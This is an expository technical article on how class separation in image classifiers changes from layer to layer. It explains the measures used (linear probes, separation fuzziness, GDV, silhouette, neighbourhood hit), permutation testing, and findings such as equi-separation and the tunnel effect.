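# How class separation develops across the layers of a convolutional image classifier, and what t-SNE plots can and cannot show about it

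## Layers, activations and class clouds

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as cat, dog, ship or truck. A convolutional neural network does this in stages called layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before, starting with the pixel brightnesses, and the last layer outputs one score per class. A training procedure adjusts the coefficients of this arithmetic over many labelled images until the correct class usually has the highest score.

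Each layer of the network gives an image a different numerical description, so we can check whether a given layer places images of cats near each other and away from images of dogs. To see how this separation between classes changes from the first layer to the last, researchers often use t-SNE, a method that places points in a plane so that near neighbours stay near. They draw one map per layer and compare the maps. How much can a two-dimensional map show about separation in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions?

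According to the Stanford lecture slides *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers, a design from language processing, have since replaced them.

### One image, step by step

In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues trained a network small enough to follow by hand. Its input is a 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph. Each pixel has three brightness values (red, green and blue), so the input is an array of 32 × 32 × 3, or 3,072, numbers.

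The first operation is a convolution. A filter is a small block of weights, here 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 weights. The network places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, and adds the 27 products and a constant, the bias, to get one number. It then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation until the filter has covered the whole image. The result is a grid of numbers that are large wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. Li and colleagues note that training often produces first-layer filters for oriented edges and for opposing colours. This network has 32 filters in its first layer, and their grids are stacked to form a new array.

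A filter of width K fits into W − K + 1 positions along a row of W pixels, so a 3 × 3 filter would shrink a grid 32 pixels wide to 30. The usual remedy is to first add a border of zeros, P pixels wide, around the image. The output width is then W − K + 1 + 2P, which is 32 when P = 1.

The rectifier, max(0, z), follows the convolution. It replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without it, a single layer could do the work of the whole stack, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

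Max-pooling, which has no weights to train, cuts the grid into 2 × 2 blocks and keeps only the largest number in each. A block holding 1, 1, 5 and 6 becomes 6. This halves the width and height and makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the object in the picture.

| Step | Shape of the output | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 |
| Convolution with 32 filters, rectifier | 32 × 32 × 32 | 32,768 |
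| Convolution with 32 filters, rectifier | 32 × 32 × 32 | 32,768 |
| Max-pooling | 16 × 16 × 32 | 8,192 |
| Convolution with 64 filters, rectifier | 16 × 16 × 64 | 16,384 |
| Convolution with 64 filters, rectifier | 16 × 16 × 64 | 16,384 |
| Max-pooling | 8 × 8 × 64 | 4,096 |
| Fully connected layer, rectifier | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Fully connected layer, rectifier | 512 | 512 |
| Fully connected layer, softmax | 10 | 10 |

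The shapes in the table assume that every convolution pads its input with a border of zeros. The layer sizes support this assumption, because 8 × 8 × 64 is 4,096 and the version of the network for 28 × 28 images has 3,136 neurons at the same point, which is 7 × 7 × 64.

In a fully connected layer, each output number (or neuron) is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer, plus a bias. This is the first layer where one number can depend on the whole picture. Given the filter sizes, a number in the 8 × 8 × 64 array depends on a patch of at most 16 × 16 pixels.

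The last layer computes ten such sums, z₁ to z₁₀, one per class. Softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

With three classes and scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.13, 0.87 and 0.001. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability.

### From arrays to clouds

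To compare two images at some layer one needs a distance between their arrays, and the simplest way to get one is to flatten each array into a list. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, show this on an image of four pixels: rows of 56, 231 and 24, 2 become the list (56, 231, 24, 2). The 8 × 8 × 64 array becomes a list of 4,096 numbers in the same way. Any order will do as long as it is the same for every image, because the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between lists a and b,

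d(a, b) = √ Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²,

compares them entry by entry. Flattening does throw away the information about which entries were neighbours in the picture. Shift a dog sideways and its numbers land in different places on the list, so the distance can be large although little of interest has changed.

An image's activation vector at a layer is the list of numbers that the layer outputs for that image. Studies differ in what they record. In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (2020), Cohen, Chung and colleagues took the numbers after the rectifier and covered layers from the pixels onward, whereas Rauber and colleagues used only the fully connected layers of their convolutional networks. "The last layer" can therefore mean 512 numbers in one study and the ten outputs in another.

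An activation vector with 512 entries is a point in a 512-dimensional space. When a thousand cat pictures pass through the network, each layer produces a thousand points, which form the class cloud of cats at that layer. Class separation is how far apart a layer's class clouds are relative to their spread, and it can be measured in more than one way. The idea is older than current networks and came partly from neuroscience. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) used the term "object tangling" for the difficulty the brain has to overcome to recognize objects. Cohen and colleagues call the set of responses to one object an object manifold, or a point-cloud manifold when the responses are to separate images of a class. Their illustration shows a cat manifold and a dog manifold that are tangled together in early layers and are separate in the last one. *Stochastic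 Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (2026) uses the same two animals to introduce the problem.

At the input, where the activation vector is just the list of pixel values, class clouds overlap badly. For example, a picture might show a cat that fills a quarter of the frame against a white background. Making the background dark changes 2,304 numbers, three quarters of the total, by perhaps 200 each, which puts the two pictures a Euclidean distance of about 9,600 apart. Keeping the white background but replacing the cat with a dog of the same size and similar colour changes only 768 numbers, by perhaps 60 each, for a distance of about 1,700. The original picture is therefore much closer to the picture of the dog than to the picture of the same cat on a dark background.

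Real photographs behave much like this. *First Approaches for Image Classification*, lecture notes that Seoul National University adapted from the Stanford course, includes a dog whose neighbour is a frog because both stand on white, and a horse whose nearest match is a red car, presumably because both have dark backgrounds. The notes also give accuracies for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image in pixel space. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it is right 35.4% of the time with the Euclidean distance and 38.6% with the sum of absolute differences, compared with 10% for guessing. So pixels carry some information about the class, and the clouds are not completely mixed, but an image's nearest neighbour usually belongs to a different class.

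The other end of the network has to look different, and the reason is in the arithmetic of the final layer. Its score for class j is wⱼ · a + bⱼ, where a is the activation vector of the layer before and wⱼ is a list of weights. Cat beats dog when

(w_cat − w_dog) · a + (b_cat − b_dog) > 0.

The points where this expression equals zero form a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a straight line, with "cat" on one side and "dog" on the other. Because this boundary is always flat, the network can classify every image correctly only if the earlier layers produce clouds that flat boundaries can separate. The network in the table classified 79.19% of its test photographs correctly, and the activation vectors of the others lay on the wrong side of at least one boundary.

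In many arrangements of points, no flat cut separates the classes. Li and colleagues list a few, including one where a class forms a ring with the other class inside and outside it. Earlier layers can rearrange the points so that a flat cut works. For example, if class A has two points on a line at −1 and 1, and class B has one point at 0, no single threshold separates them. But if each point x passes through two rectified neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), the A points move to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the B point moves to (0, 0), so a straight line can separate the classes.

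### Classes, clusters and held-out images

A flat cut can separate the classes in a layer even if they don't form ten tight balls of points with empty space around them. A class is a set of images that people have given the same label, while a cluster is a group of points that lie close together, whatever their labels. *Classes are not Clusters* (Jeon, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how one class can consist of several clusters, how several classes can merge into one cluster, and how a cut can separate two classes that have no gap between them.

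Horses are a plausible case of the first kind. In the SNU notes, a linear classifier fitted to pixels learns a "horse" template that appears to have two heads, because some horses in the photographs face left and others face right. A layer need not place the two groups together, even though they share a label. With handwritten digits, people tend to expect a map with ten clean clusters, one per digit. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) points out that when the clusters don't appear, the map may have failed to show them, or the data may never have had that structure.

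It also matters which images make up the cloud. A sufficiently flexible network can fit its training images by memorising them. The extreme case is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which scores perfectly on its training images because each one's nearest neighbour is itself. Held-out images, which are not used in training, are the better test of whether a layer separates cats from dogs in general.

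A hyperplane that separates two classes perfectly can mean very little if there are few points and many dimensions. Cohen and colleagues use a classical result that in N dimensions, a hyperplane can almost always separate randomly placed points with random two-way labels if there are fewer than 2N of them. The limit is 6,144 points for 3,072 pixel values and 1,024 for a layer of 512 neurons. With 2,000 random points, a separating hyperplane would nearly always exist in the pixel space and almost never in the layer's space, although neither set has any real classes. A hyperplane fitted to one set of images is evidence about the layer only if it also separates the classes in other images.

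### Datasets and network types

Most studies of how class separation changes across layers use a few public datasets of small images, each with ten classes and a fixed split into training and test images.

- MNIST contains handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels in greyscale. It is the easiest of the four.
- Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows items of clothing, and is somewhat harder.
- SVHN contains house-number digits cut from colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels.
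- CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles, also 32 × 32, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. It is the set behind the nearest-neighbour accuracies above.

Some work uses ImageNet instead, a much larger collection of labelled photographs at higher resolution.

A multilayer perceptron has only fully connected layers and receives the image already flattened. The one that Rauber and colleagues trained for colour images has 3,072 inputs, four hidden layers (those between input and output) of 1,000 neurons each, and ten outputs. VGG networks, from the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, are versions of the design in the table with more layers. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. A ResNet, or residual network, adds the input of each small block of layers to the block's output, which makes it practical to train networks with a hundred layers or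 more.

### Projecting a cloud onto a plane

Nobody can look at a cloud in 4,096 dimensions, and larger networks can have far more dimensions. In *Looking at activations*, Fleuret counts up to about 800,000 for an ImageNet photograph inside a 152-layer ResNet.

The oldest common method for plotting activations in two dimensions is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Keeping the first two directions gives a plot in which each axis is a fixed weighted sum of the original activations. PCA ignores the class labels, so the first axis may mostly show background brightness if that varies more than anything else.

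PCA is a linear projection, so an empty strip between two groups in a PCA plot corresponds to an empty slab between them in the full space. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) examines a dataset in which PCA splits a single class, "abnormal", into one large dense region and two smaller ones, which is good evidence that the class is not one cluster. Groups that overlap in the plot may still be far apart in a direction that the plot leaves out. PCA also handles curved shapes poorly. Fleuret explains that if the points lie on a rolled-up sheet, PCA "wastes" dimensions on the curvature even though the sheet has only two. For the layers of a network, he uses t-SNE instead.

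## Measuring class separation without a picture

A measure of class separation can use all of a layer's dimensions, while a two-dimensional plot leaves out nearly all of them. It also gives a single number per layer, which is easier to compare than a picture. But researchers use several measures, and for some arrangements of points, one measure takes its best possible value while another takes its worst.

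### Linear probes and separation fuzziness

The most direct way to find out whether flat boundaries separate the classes in a layer is to fit some. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on one layer's activation vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, define the probe for layer k as

p = softmax(W hₖ + b)

where hₖ is the activation vector, W holds one list of weights per class and b holds one constant per class. This is the arithmetic of the network's own last layer, applied to an earlier one. Training chooses W and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p for the correct class. The loss is convex in W and b, so there are no local minima for training to get stuck in. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout, and Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers at many points in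 the network.

The usual score is the share of images the probe classifies correctly. It depends only on which side of each boundary a point lies, so it does not measure how far the point is from the boundary or whether a class forms one cluster or several.

A later layer can score higher because its information about the class is in a form that is easier to use, not because it contains more of it. Each layer computes its output from what came before, so it can lose information but cannot add any. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the picture would help someone standing in front of the lion.

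Separation fuzziness needs no training. It is the variation within classes divided by the variation between them. He and Su (2023), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, write xₖᵢ for the activation vector of image i in class k, x̄ₖ for the mean of the nₖ images in that class, and x̄ for the mean of all n images. Then

SSb = (1/n) Σₖ nₖ (x̄ₖ − x̄)(x̄ₖ − x̄)ᵀ

SSw = (1/n) Σₖ Σᵢ (xₖᵢ − x̄ₖ)(xₖᵢ − x̄ₖ)ᵀ

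D = Tr(SSw SSb⁺)

SSb and SSw are square matrices with one row and one column per neuron. SSb describes how the class means scatter around the overall mean, and SSw describes how the images scatter around their class means. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower D means better separation.

The superscript + marks the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which replaces division. Ten class means vary in at most nine directions, so in a layer of 512 neurons SSb is zero in at least 503 directions and has no ordinary inverse. The pseudo-inverse inverts SSb where it is not zero and leaves zeros elsewhere. Fuzziness therefore does not depend on spread perpendicular to the differences between class means.

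For two classes of equal size, the formula reduces to D = (2σ/δ)², where δ is the distance between the two means and σ is the within-class standard deviation along the line joining the means. D is 1 when the means are two standard deviations apart.

The reliance on means is a weakness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, argue that mean-based measures are sensitive to outliers, and that training sometimes produces abnormal activations. Different classes can also have the same mean. In the earlier example with class A at −1 and 1 on a line and class B at 0, both means are 0. SSb and its pseudo-inverse are then 0, so D is 0, the best possible score, even though no single threshold separates the classes. Moving B to 0.01 raises D to 30,000.

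### Distances and neighbours

Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, argue against probes because a probe's accuracy reflects both the network's layers and the added classifier. This is partly right, since the accuracy does depend on how well the probe was trained, but training a probe separately does not change the activation vectors.

Their alternative, the General Discrimination Value (GDV), compares average distances. The first step rescales each neuron's activations by subtracting their mean μ and dividing by twice their standard deviation σ:

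s = (x − μ) / 2σ

Then, for a layer with N neurons and L classes,

GDV = (1/√N) × [mean over the L classes of d(l) − mean over all pairs of classes of d(l, m)]

where d(l) is the average distance between two images of class l, and d(l, m) is the average distance between an image of class l and an image of class m. The GDV is about 0 for shuffled labels and falls as the classes separate. For two Gaussian clouds centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1), Schilling and colleagues obtained −0.72 when the standard deviation was 0.2 and −0.14 when it was 1. The fuzziness of the same two pairs of clouds is about 0.08 and 2.

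Schilling and colleagues give −1 as the value for perfect separation. Two classes of equal size reach it when each shrinks to a single point, but ten classes of equal size cannot, because the rescaling fixes the average squared distance over all pairs of images. This keeps the ten-class GDV above roughly −0.75, so a value of −0.4 on a ten-class dataset is closer to the best possible value than a comparison with −1 suggests.

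The silhouette score is older. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, designed it to check the output of clustering algorithms, and for class separation the classes take the place of the clusters. Let a(i) be the average distance from image i to the other images of its class, and b(i) the average distance from image i to the images of the nearest other class. Then

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

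and the silhouette score is the average of s(i) over all images, which Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, also use to measure the strength of a clustering. A value near 1 means that images lie much closer to their own class than to any other, and a negative value means that they lie closer to another class. In one of Rousseeuw's examples, students rated how different twelve countries were, and an algorithm divided the countries into two groups. India, which landed in a group with four Communist countries, had a value of −0.04 and could just as well have gone into the other group.

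Rousseeuw recommends the score for compact, clearly separated clusters and notes that average distances work best when clusters are roughly spherical. A class split into two distant clusters can score below zero, because a(i) includes distances to the far cluster.

The silhouette score also tends to be low in wide layers. Suppose two classes form round Gaussian clouds in a layer of 512 neurons, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and means 10 apart. A linear boundary halfway between the means misclassifies about one point in 3.5 million. But small differences in 512 directions add up, so points in the same class are typically 32 apart and points in different classes 33.5 apart, which gives a silhouette score of only about 0.05. The GDV is about −0.03 if the difference between the means is spread evenly over the neurons.

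The neighbourhood hit, which Rauber and colleagues used, is based on counting:

NH = (1/n) Σᵢ (number of the k nearest neighbours of image i that share its class) / k

The neighbourhood hit depends only on the order of the distances, so the width of a gap between classes doesn't affect it. In the 512-neuron example with a thousand images per class, it is close to 1 because the nearest few neighbours nearly always come from the same cloud. The choice of k matters when classes are small or consist of several small clusters.

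### Four points on which the measures disagree

If class A has points at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and class B has points at (−10, 1) and (10, 1), the horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes perfectly. A probe trained on any three of these points to find the line with the widest margin also classifies the fourth correctly, so the separation isn't just a result of having few points.

The class means are (0, 0) and (0, 1), so they differ only vertically, while the points within each class differ only horizontally. SSb has a single non-zero entry, 0.25, for the vertical direction, and SSw has a single non-zero entry, 100, for the horizontal direction. Multiplying SSw by the pseudo-inverse of SSb therefore gives a zero matrix, so the fuzziness is 0.

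The distances give a different result. The point (−10, 0) is 20 away from the other member of its class. Its distances to the two B points are 1 and about 20.02, which average 10.51. Its silhouette value is therefore (10.51 − 20) / 20, or about −0.47, and by symmetry the other three points have the same value. Each point's nearest neighbour belongs to the other class, so the neighbourhood hit for k = 1 is 0, the lowest possible score.

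The rescaling step in the GDV turns the long rectangle into a square with sides of length 1. The average distance is then 1 within classes and 1.207 between them, so the GDV is (1 − 1.207) / √2, or about −0.15. This is almost the same as the GDV for the two heavily overlapping Gaussian clouds.

Two simple changes to the points show where the disagreement comes from.

| Measure | Original points | Rotated by 45° | Horizontal axis shrunk 100-fold |
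|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best linear probe | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Separation fuzziness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General Discrimination Value | −0.15 | 0.47 | −0.15 |
| Silhouette score | −0.47 | −0.47 | 0.80 |
| Neighbourhood hit, k = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Rotation preserves every distance between points but moves the GDV from slightly good to very bad, because the GDV rescales each neuron separately and rotation changes each neuron's values. Shrinking the horizontal axis brings the two points of each class together, so the silhouette score and the neighbourhood hit become good. A network layer could do this with one small weight. A probe can do the equivalent by giving the horizontal axis zero weight, so its accuracy was perfect from the start.

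"Separated" can mean that a flat boundary divides the classes, that images are closer on average to their own class, or that an image's nearest neighbours share its class. A flat boundary does not guarantee either of the others. If each point in class A has a point in class B as its nearest neighbour, t-SNE would mix the two classes because it builds its map from near neighbours, even if a linear probe can separate them without error.

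The measures conflict much less on handwritten digits. In *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, Majhi (2026) reduced the pixel values of MNIST images to five dimensions with PCA, ranked the 45 pairs of digits by how poorly separated they were on each measure, and compared the rankings with a linear classifier's mistakes. The rank correlation was 0.86 for the share of the five nearest neighbours from the other class, 0.83 for a probe's error, and 0.74 for a mean-based ratio related to fuzziness. The digits 4 and 9 would have ranked as a harder pair than 0 and 1 on any of these measures.

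### When a layer has more dimensions than points

Suppose a probe must give each of n images a score of exactly +1 or −1, depending on its class. In a layer of N neurons, the probe has N weights and one constant to satisfy these n equations. If n is at most N + 1 and the activation vectors have no special alignments, a solution exists for every possible labelling, including a random one.

The first convolutional layer of the small network described earlier outputs 32,768 numbers per image, so a probe there can fit any 5,000 images perfectly. By the 2N rule for random labels, the limit is 65,536 images, so the probe could probably fit all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with labels assigned by coin flips. Training accuracy is therefore biased towards wide early layers, whether or not they separate the classes, and layers should be compared by the probe's accuracy on held-out images.

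Alain and Bengio likewise consider the loss on validation images more meaningful than the loss on training images. They also reduce the number of inputs to the probe. The first layers of Inception v3, a large image classifier, output a few million numbers per image, so the weights of a single probe would take up gigabytes. For that network, they use a fixed random subset of the numbers. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, they pool each filter's grid into a single number. Pooling discards the positions of the features, so the probe's accuracy can be lower than that of a probe on the whole layer.

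The held-out images have to be new to the network as well as to the probe. Majhi trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The network memorised 99.99% of these labels, and its last stage separated all 45 pairs of classes on the training images. Its accuracy on test images was 9.95%, no better than guessing.

Fuzziness has the same problem with dimensions. If n images form one round Gaussian cloud and get one of two labels at random, their fuzziness in a layer of N neurons is close to n/N. For 1,000 images, that is about 2 in a layer of 512 neurons but only 0.03 in a layer of 32,768, although neither layer separates the classes. It therefore matters that He and Su compute fuzziness on training images, while Schilling and colleagues mainly compute the GDV on test images. In Schilling and colleagues' perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10, training images had a better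 GDV than test images in every layer.

### Activations that merely grow

Any measure in units of distance, such as the distance between class means, can increase without the classes becoming better separated. Multiplying every activation in a layer by 10 increases such a measure tenfold, but it also makes each class's cloud of points ten times wider. Every image keeps the same nearest neighbour, and any boundary between the classes, scaled by the same factor, still separates them equally well.

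Comparing layers therefore requires a scale-free measure, one that such a change does not affect. Fuzziness is scale-free because SSw grows by a factor of 100 and SSb⁺ shrinks by the same factor, so the two changes cancel. The silhouette score is a ratio of distances, the GDV divides by the standard deviation, and the neighbourhood hit uses only the order of distances. A probe can compensate by dividing its weights by 10, but scale can still affect its accuracy if training stops early or penalises large weights.

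Majhi had this problem with a measure of overlap between classes. It surrounds each activation vector with a ball, lets the balls grow, and tracks the shape of the region where the balls of two classes meet. The first version added up the results over all ball sizes, so it had units of length. Majhi used it to compare residual networks at successive times in training. In the first epoch, which is one pass through the training images, all 1,125 statistically significant changes were increases in overlap. These increases occurred because the activations had spread out. Even with shuffled labels, the value in the network's deepest stage had grown twentyfold. When Majhi divided the measure by a typical distance between points, 485 of the 687 significant changes in that epoch were decreases.

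### The permutation test

Even a scale-free score needs a baseline. With meaningless labels, the neighbourhood hit is about 0.5 for two equal classes and about 0.1 for ten. The silhouette score for such labels is slightly negative when there are more than two classes, because b(i) uses only the nearest other class, and the fuzziness depends on the numbers of images and neurons. A permutation test finds this baseline by computing the same measure on the same activation vectors with shuffled labels. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe it as a way to assess whether a classifier has found real class structure in the data.

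1. Compute the measure with the true labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the images. The activation vectors and the number of images per class stay the same.
3. Compute the measure again in exactly the same way. If it is the accuracy of a probe, train a new probe on the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say B = 199.
5. Count the shuffles that scored at least as well as the true labels. If there are c of them, the p-value is (1 + c) / (1 + B).

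If the labels had nothing to do with the activation vectors, the true labelling would be equivalent to another random shuffle, and a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5% of the time. The added 1 counts the true labelling among the possibilities, so with 199 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. Any step that uses the labels must be repeated for each shuffle, but PCA doesn't use them, so it can run once at the start. Majhi checked the test on 500 datasets with shuffled labels and got p-values of 0.05 or less in 6.4% of them, which is within sampling error of the intended 5%.

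The four points can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so we can check every labelling. The true division has a silhouette score of −0.474, the division into left and right has 0.95, and the division along the diagonals has −0.476. Two of the three, the true division itself and the left-right one, score at least as high as the true division, so the p-value is 2/3. Even the left-right division would have a p-value of 1/3, the lowest possible with three divisions, so four points are too few to be evidence that a layer separates two classes.

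With a few hundred images, however, almost any real classes pass. All 45 pairs of digits passed Majhi's test on raw pixels. In untrained networks, between 34 and 40 of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes passed. A small p-value shows only that there is some separation. To measure how much, Majhi divides the observed overlap by the average overlap for shuffled labels, which gives about 1 for meaningless classes and close to 0 for well-separated ones. Pairs that passed the test had values from 0.05 to 0.9.

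### Testing a difference between two layers

Suppose the silhouette score is 0.21 in one layer and 0.24 in the next. Both layers may pass a permutation test, but that doesn't show whether the second separates the classes better than the first. Another sample of images might have reversed the order. Majhi points out that studies usually judge such differences by looking at a curve, without estimating how often chance alone would produce them.

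A paired version of the test addresses this. Majhi splits the images into eight groups and computes the difference between the two layers' scores on each group. If the layers separate the classes equally well, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. There are 2⁸, or 256, ways to assign signs to the eight differences, and the p-value is the share of these assignments that give an average at least as far from zero as the observed average. When all eight differences have the same sign, the p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008. With five groups, the smallest possible p-value would be 2/32, or 0.0625.

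Across 45 pairs of classes, the test should produce about two p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. Majhi adjusts for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The paired test also treats the network as fixed, so it accounts for chance variation in which images were sampled but not in training. A claim about a type of network, rather than one trained copy, requires testing several copies trained from different random starting weights.

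## How separation changes from layer to layer

By nearly every measure, a trained classifier separates the classes better in its last layers than in its first, but where the improvement happens is less settled. In 2016, Alain and Bengio found that linear probes became more accurate with depth in convolutional networks, which suggested steady progress. Some later researchers found that every layer contributes about equally, others that the early layers account for almost all of the improvement, and others that separation improves little until the last layers.

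### Equal progress per layer

He and Su measured separation fuzziness after each layer of fully connected networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers. The networks had 100 neurons per layer and learned to classify Fashion-MNIST images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. Fuzziness fell by about the same factor at every layer:

Dₗ ≈ ρˡ D₀

Here D₀ is the fuzziness of the raw pixels, Dₗ is the fuzziness after l layers, and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The logarithm of Dₗ therefore falls linearly with l. He and Su call this the law of equi-separation.

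In one of their 20-layer networks, ρ was 0.818, so each layer removed about 18% of the remaining fuzziness. At that rate, the fuzziness halves every ln 2 / ln(1/0.818) = 3.45 layers. The twentieth layer only computes the class scores, so only the first 19 separate the classes. Since 0.818¹⁹ is 0.022, about 2% of the initial fuzziness is left after those layers.

The main evidence for the law is the correlation between log D and the layer number, which was between −0.997 and −1 in all nine combinations of three depths and three training methods. But a correlation can be close to −1 even when the relationship isn't a straight line. If the first half of a 20-layer network reduced log D twice as fast per layer as the second half, the correlation would still be about −0.99. He and Su themselves treat a correlation of −0.971 as a failure of the law. They got this by training the first ten layers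 of a network with the last ten frozen, then the last ten with the first ten frozen.

Each network was also trained on only 1,000 images, and He and Su computed the fuzziness on those same images. Their normally trained 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 fitted its training images perfectly but classified only 23.85% of test images correctly. The nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels gets 35.4%, though with many more training images. He and Su also trained each network at five or seven learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights) and kept the version that fitted the law best. This selection partly explains the near-perfect correlations. It can't be the only cause of the pattern, because they also found it at three fixed learning rates in a nine-layer network.

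The straight line appears only during training. In an untrained network, fuzziness can rise from layer to layer. Early in training, the first layers improve faster than the later ones, which then catch up. In the 20-layer network, the line was clear by epoch 100 of 600, with a correlation of −0.996. The last layer's fuzziness kept falling until after epoch 400, so the line appears well before neural collapse. In that late-training state, each class's last-layer features shrink towards their mean, and the class means are evenly spaced.

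The evidence is weaker for convolutional networks. He and Su found an approximate version of the law in AlexNet (an early ImageNet classifier) and several VGG networks, and the fit improved when they changed the filter size and the number of channels. They write that the law needs "a delicate balance" among depth, filter size, pooling and image size. In small residual networks, the law held from block to block but not from layer to layer. It was less clear in ResNet-18, and also unclear in networks without batch normalisation, a step that rescales each neuron's activations to a common mean and spread. They found only a "fuzzy version" of the law on test images.

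*The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports a similar straight line in networks with rectifiers and in purely linear ones. Its measure of separation differs from He and Su's fuzziness because it divides by the total between-class variation. A linear layer can improve this measure by shrinking the directions in which images of the same class differ, whereas an invertible linear layer leaves fuzziness unchanged.

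### Probes that level off early

Separation can also rise quickly and then stay flat, instead of progressing equally at every layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe on each layer of several networks and recorded the first layer at which its accuracy passed 95% of the network's final accuracy. In VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, this was layer 7 of 19. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel.

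The table gives the first layer that passed each threshold. CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Dataset | 95% of final accuracy | 98% of final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
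| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

Class separation is mostly complete early in the perceptron and VGG-19, but this is less true of ResNet-34. On CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 95% to 98% makes ResNet-34's tunnel start nine layers later. On CIFAR-100, the probe doesn't pass even the 95% threshold until layer 29 of 34.

A threshold of 95% of final accuracy can also leave many errors for the tunnel to correct. If a network's final accuracy is 93%, a probe passes the threshold at 88.4%, where it makes 11.6 errors per hundred images. The full network makes 7, so the tunnel could still remove 40% of the errors.

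Even where the probe's accuracy is flat, the activation vectors keep changing. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions in which each layer's activations vary appreciably, defined as those whose singular value in the covariance matrix is at least a thousandth of the largest. In the tunnel of VGG-19, this number fell to about ten, the number of classes. Points in the same class moved closer together, and the class centres moved apart. These changes barely affect the probe's accuracy because the points were already on the correct side of its boundaries.

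The extractor ended at about the same layer in perceptrons of different depths, so adding layers lengthened only the tunnel. Masarczyk and colleagues also trained VGG networks with fewer convolutional layers and got similar accuracy until the network was shorter than the original extractor. Increasing the number of classes lengthened the extractor, but adding images without changing the number of classes did not.

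The tunnel forms early in training. In VGG-19, the number of directions in the deeper layers collapsed within the first 75 steps, less than one pass through the data. After that, the tunnel's weights changed much less than the extractor's. The network's accuracy still dropped considerably when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training.

### Unfamiliar images

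The compression can make the network's activations less useful for a new task. Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted new probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most of their experiments, accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and fell from there to the final layer. This makes sense if the later layers discard variation that doesn't help to distinguish the original ten classes, such as the differences between dog breeds.

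Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested how general this decline is. They trained 64 networks from the VGG, ResNet and vision transformer families and fitted 8,604 linear probes, some to the original classes and some to eight unfamiliar datasets. For each unfamiliar dataset, they divided probe accuracy at the layer just before the class scores by probe accuracy at the best layer, so a network with no tunnel would score 100%.

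Averaged over the eight datasets, 39 of the 64 networks scored below 80%, which Harun and colleagues call a strong tunnel. Another 13 had medium tunnels, 8 had weak ones, and 4 had essentially none. All the networks trained on CIFAR images had a tunnel. Among networks trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it depended on the training conditions:

- Random cropping and flipping of the training images raised the average score from 64% to 78%.
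- Larger images helped. In a 17-layer VGG network, accuracy on unfamiliar data began to fall at layer 9 with 32 × 32 images and at layer 13 with 224 × 224 images.
- More classes helped even when the total number of training images stayed at 10,000.
- More layers hurt. An 11-layer VGG network kept 89% of its best accuracy and a 17-layer one kept 69%.

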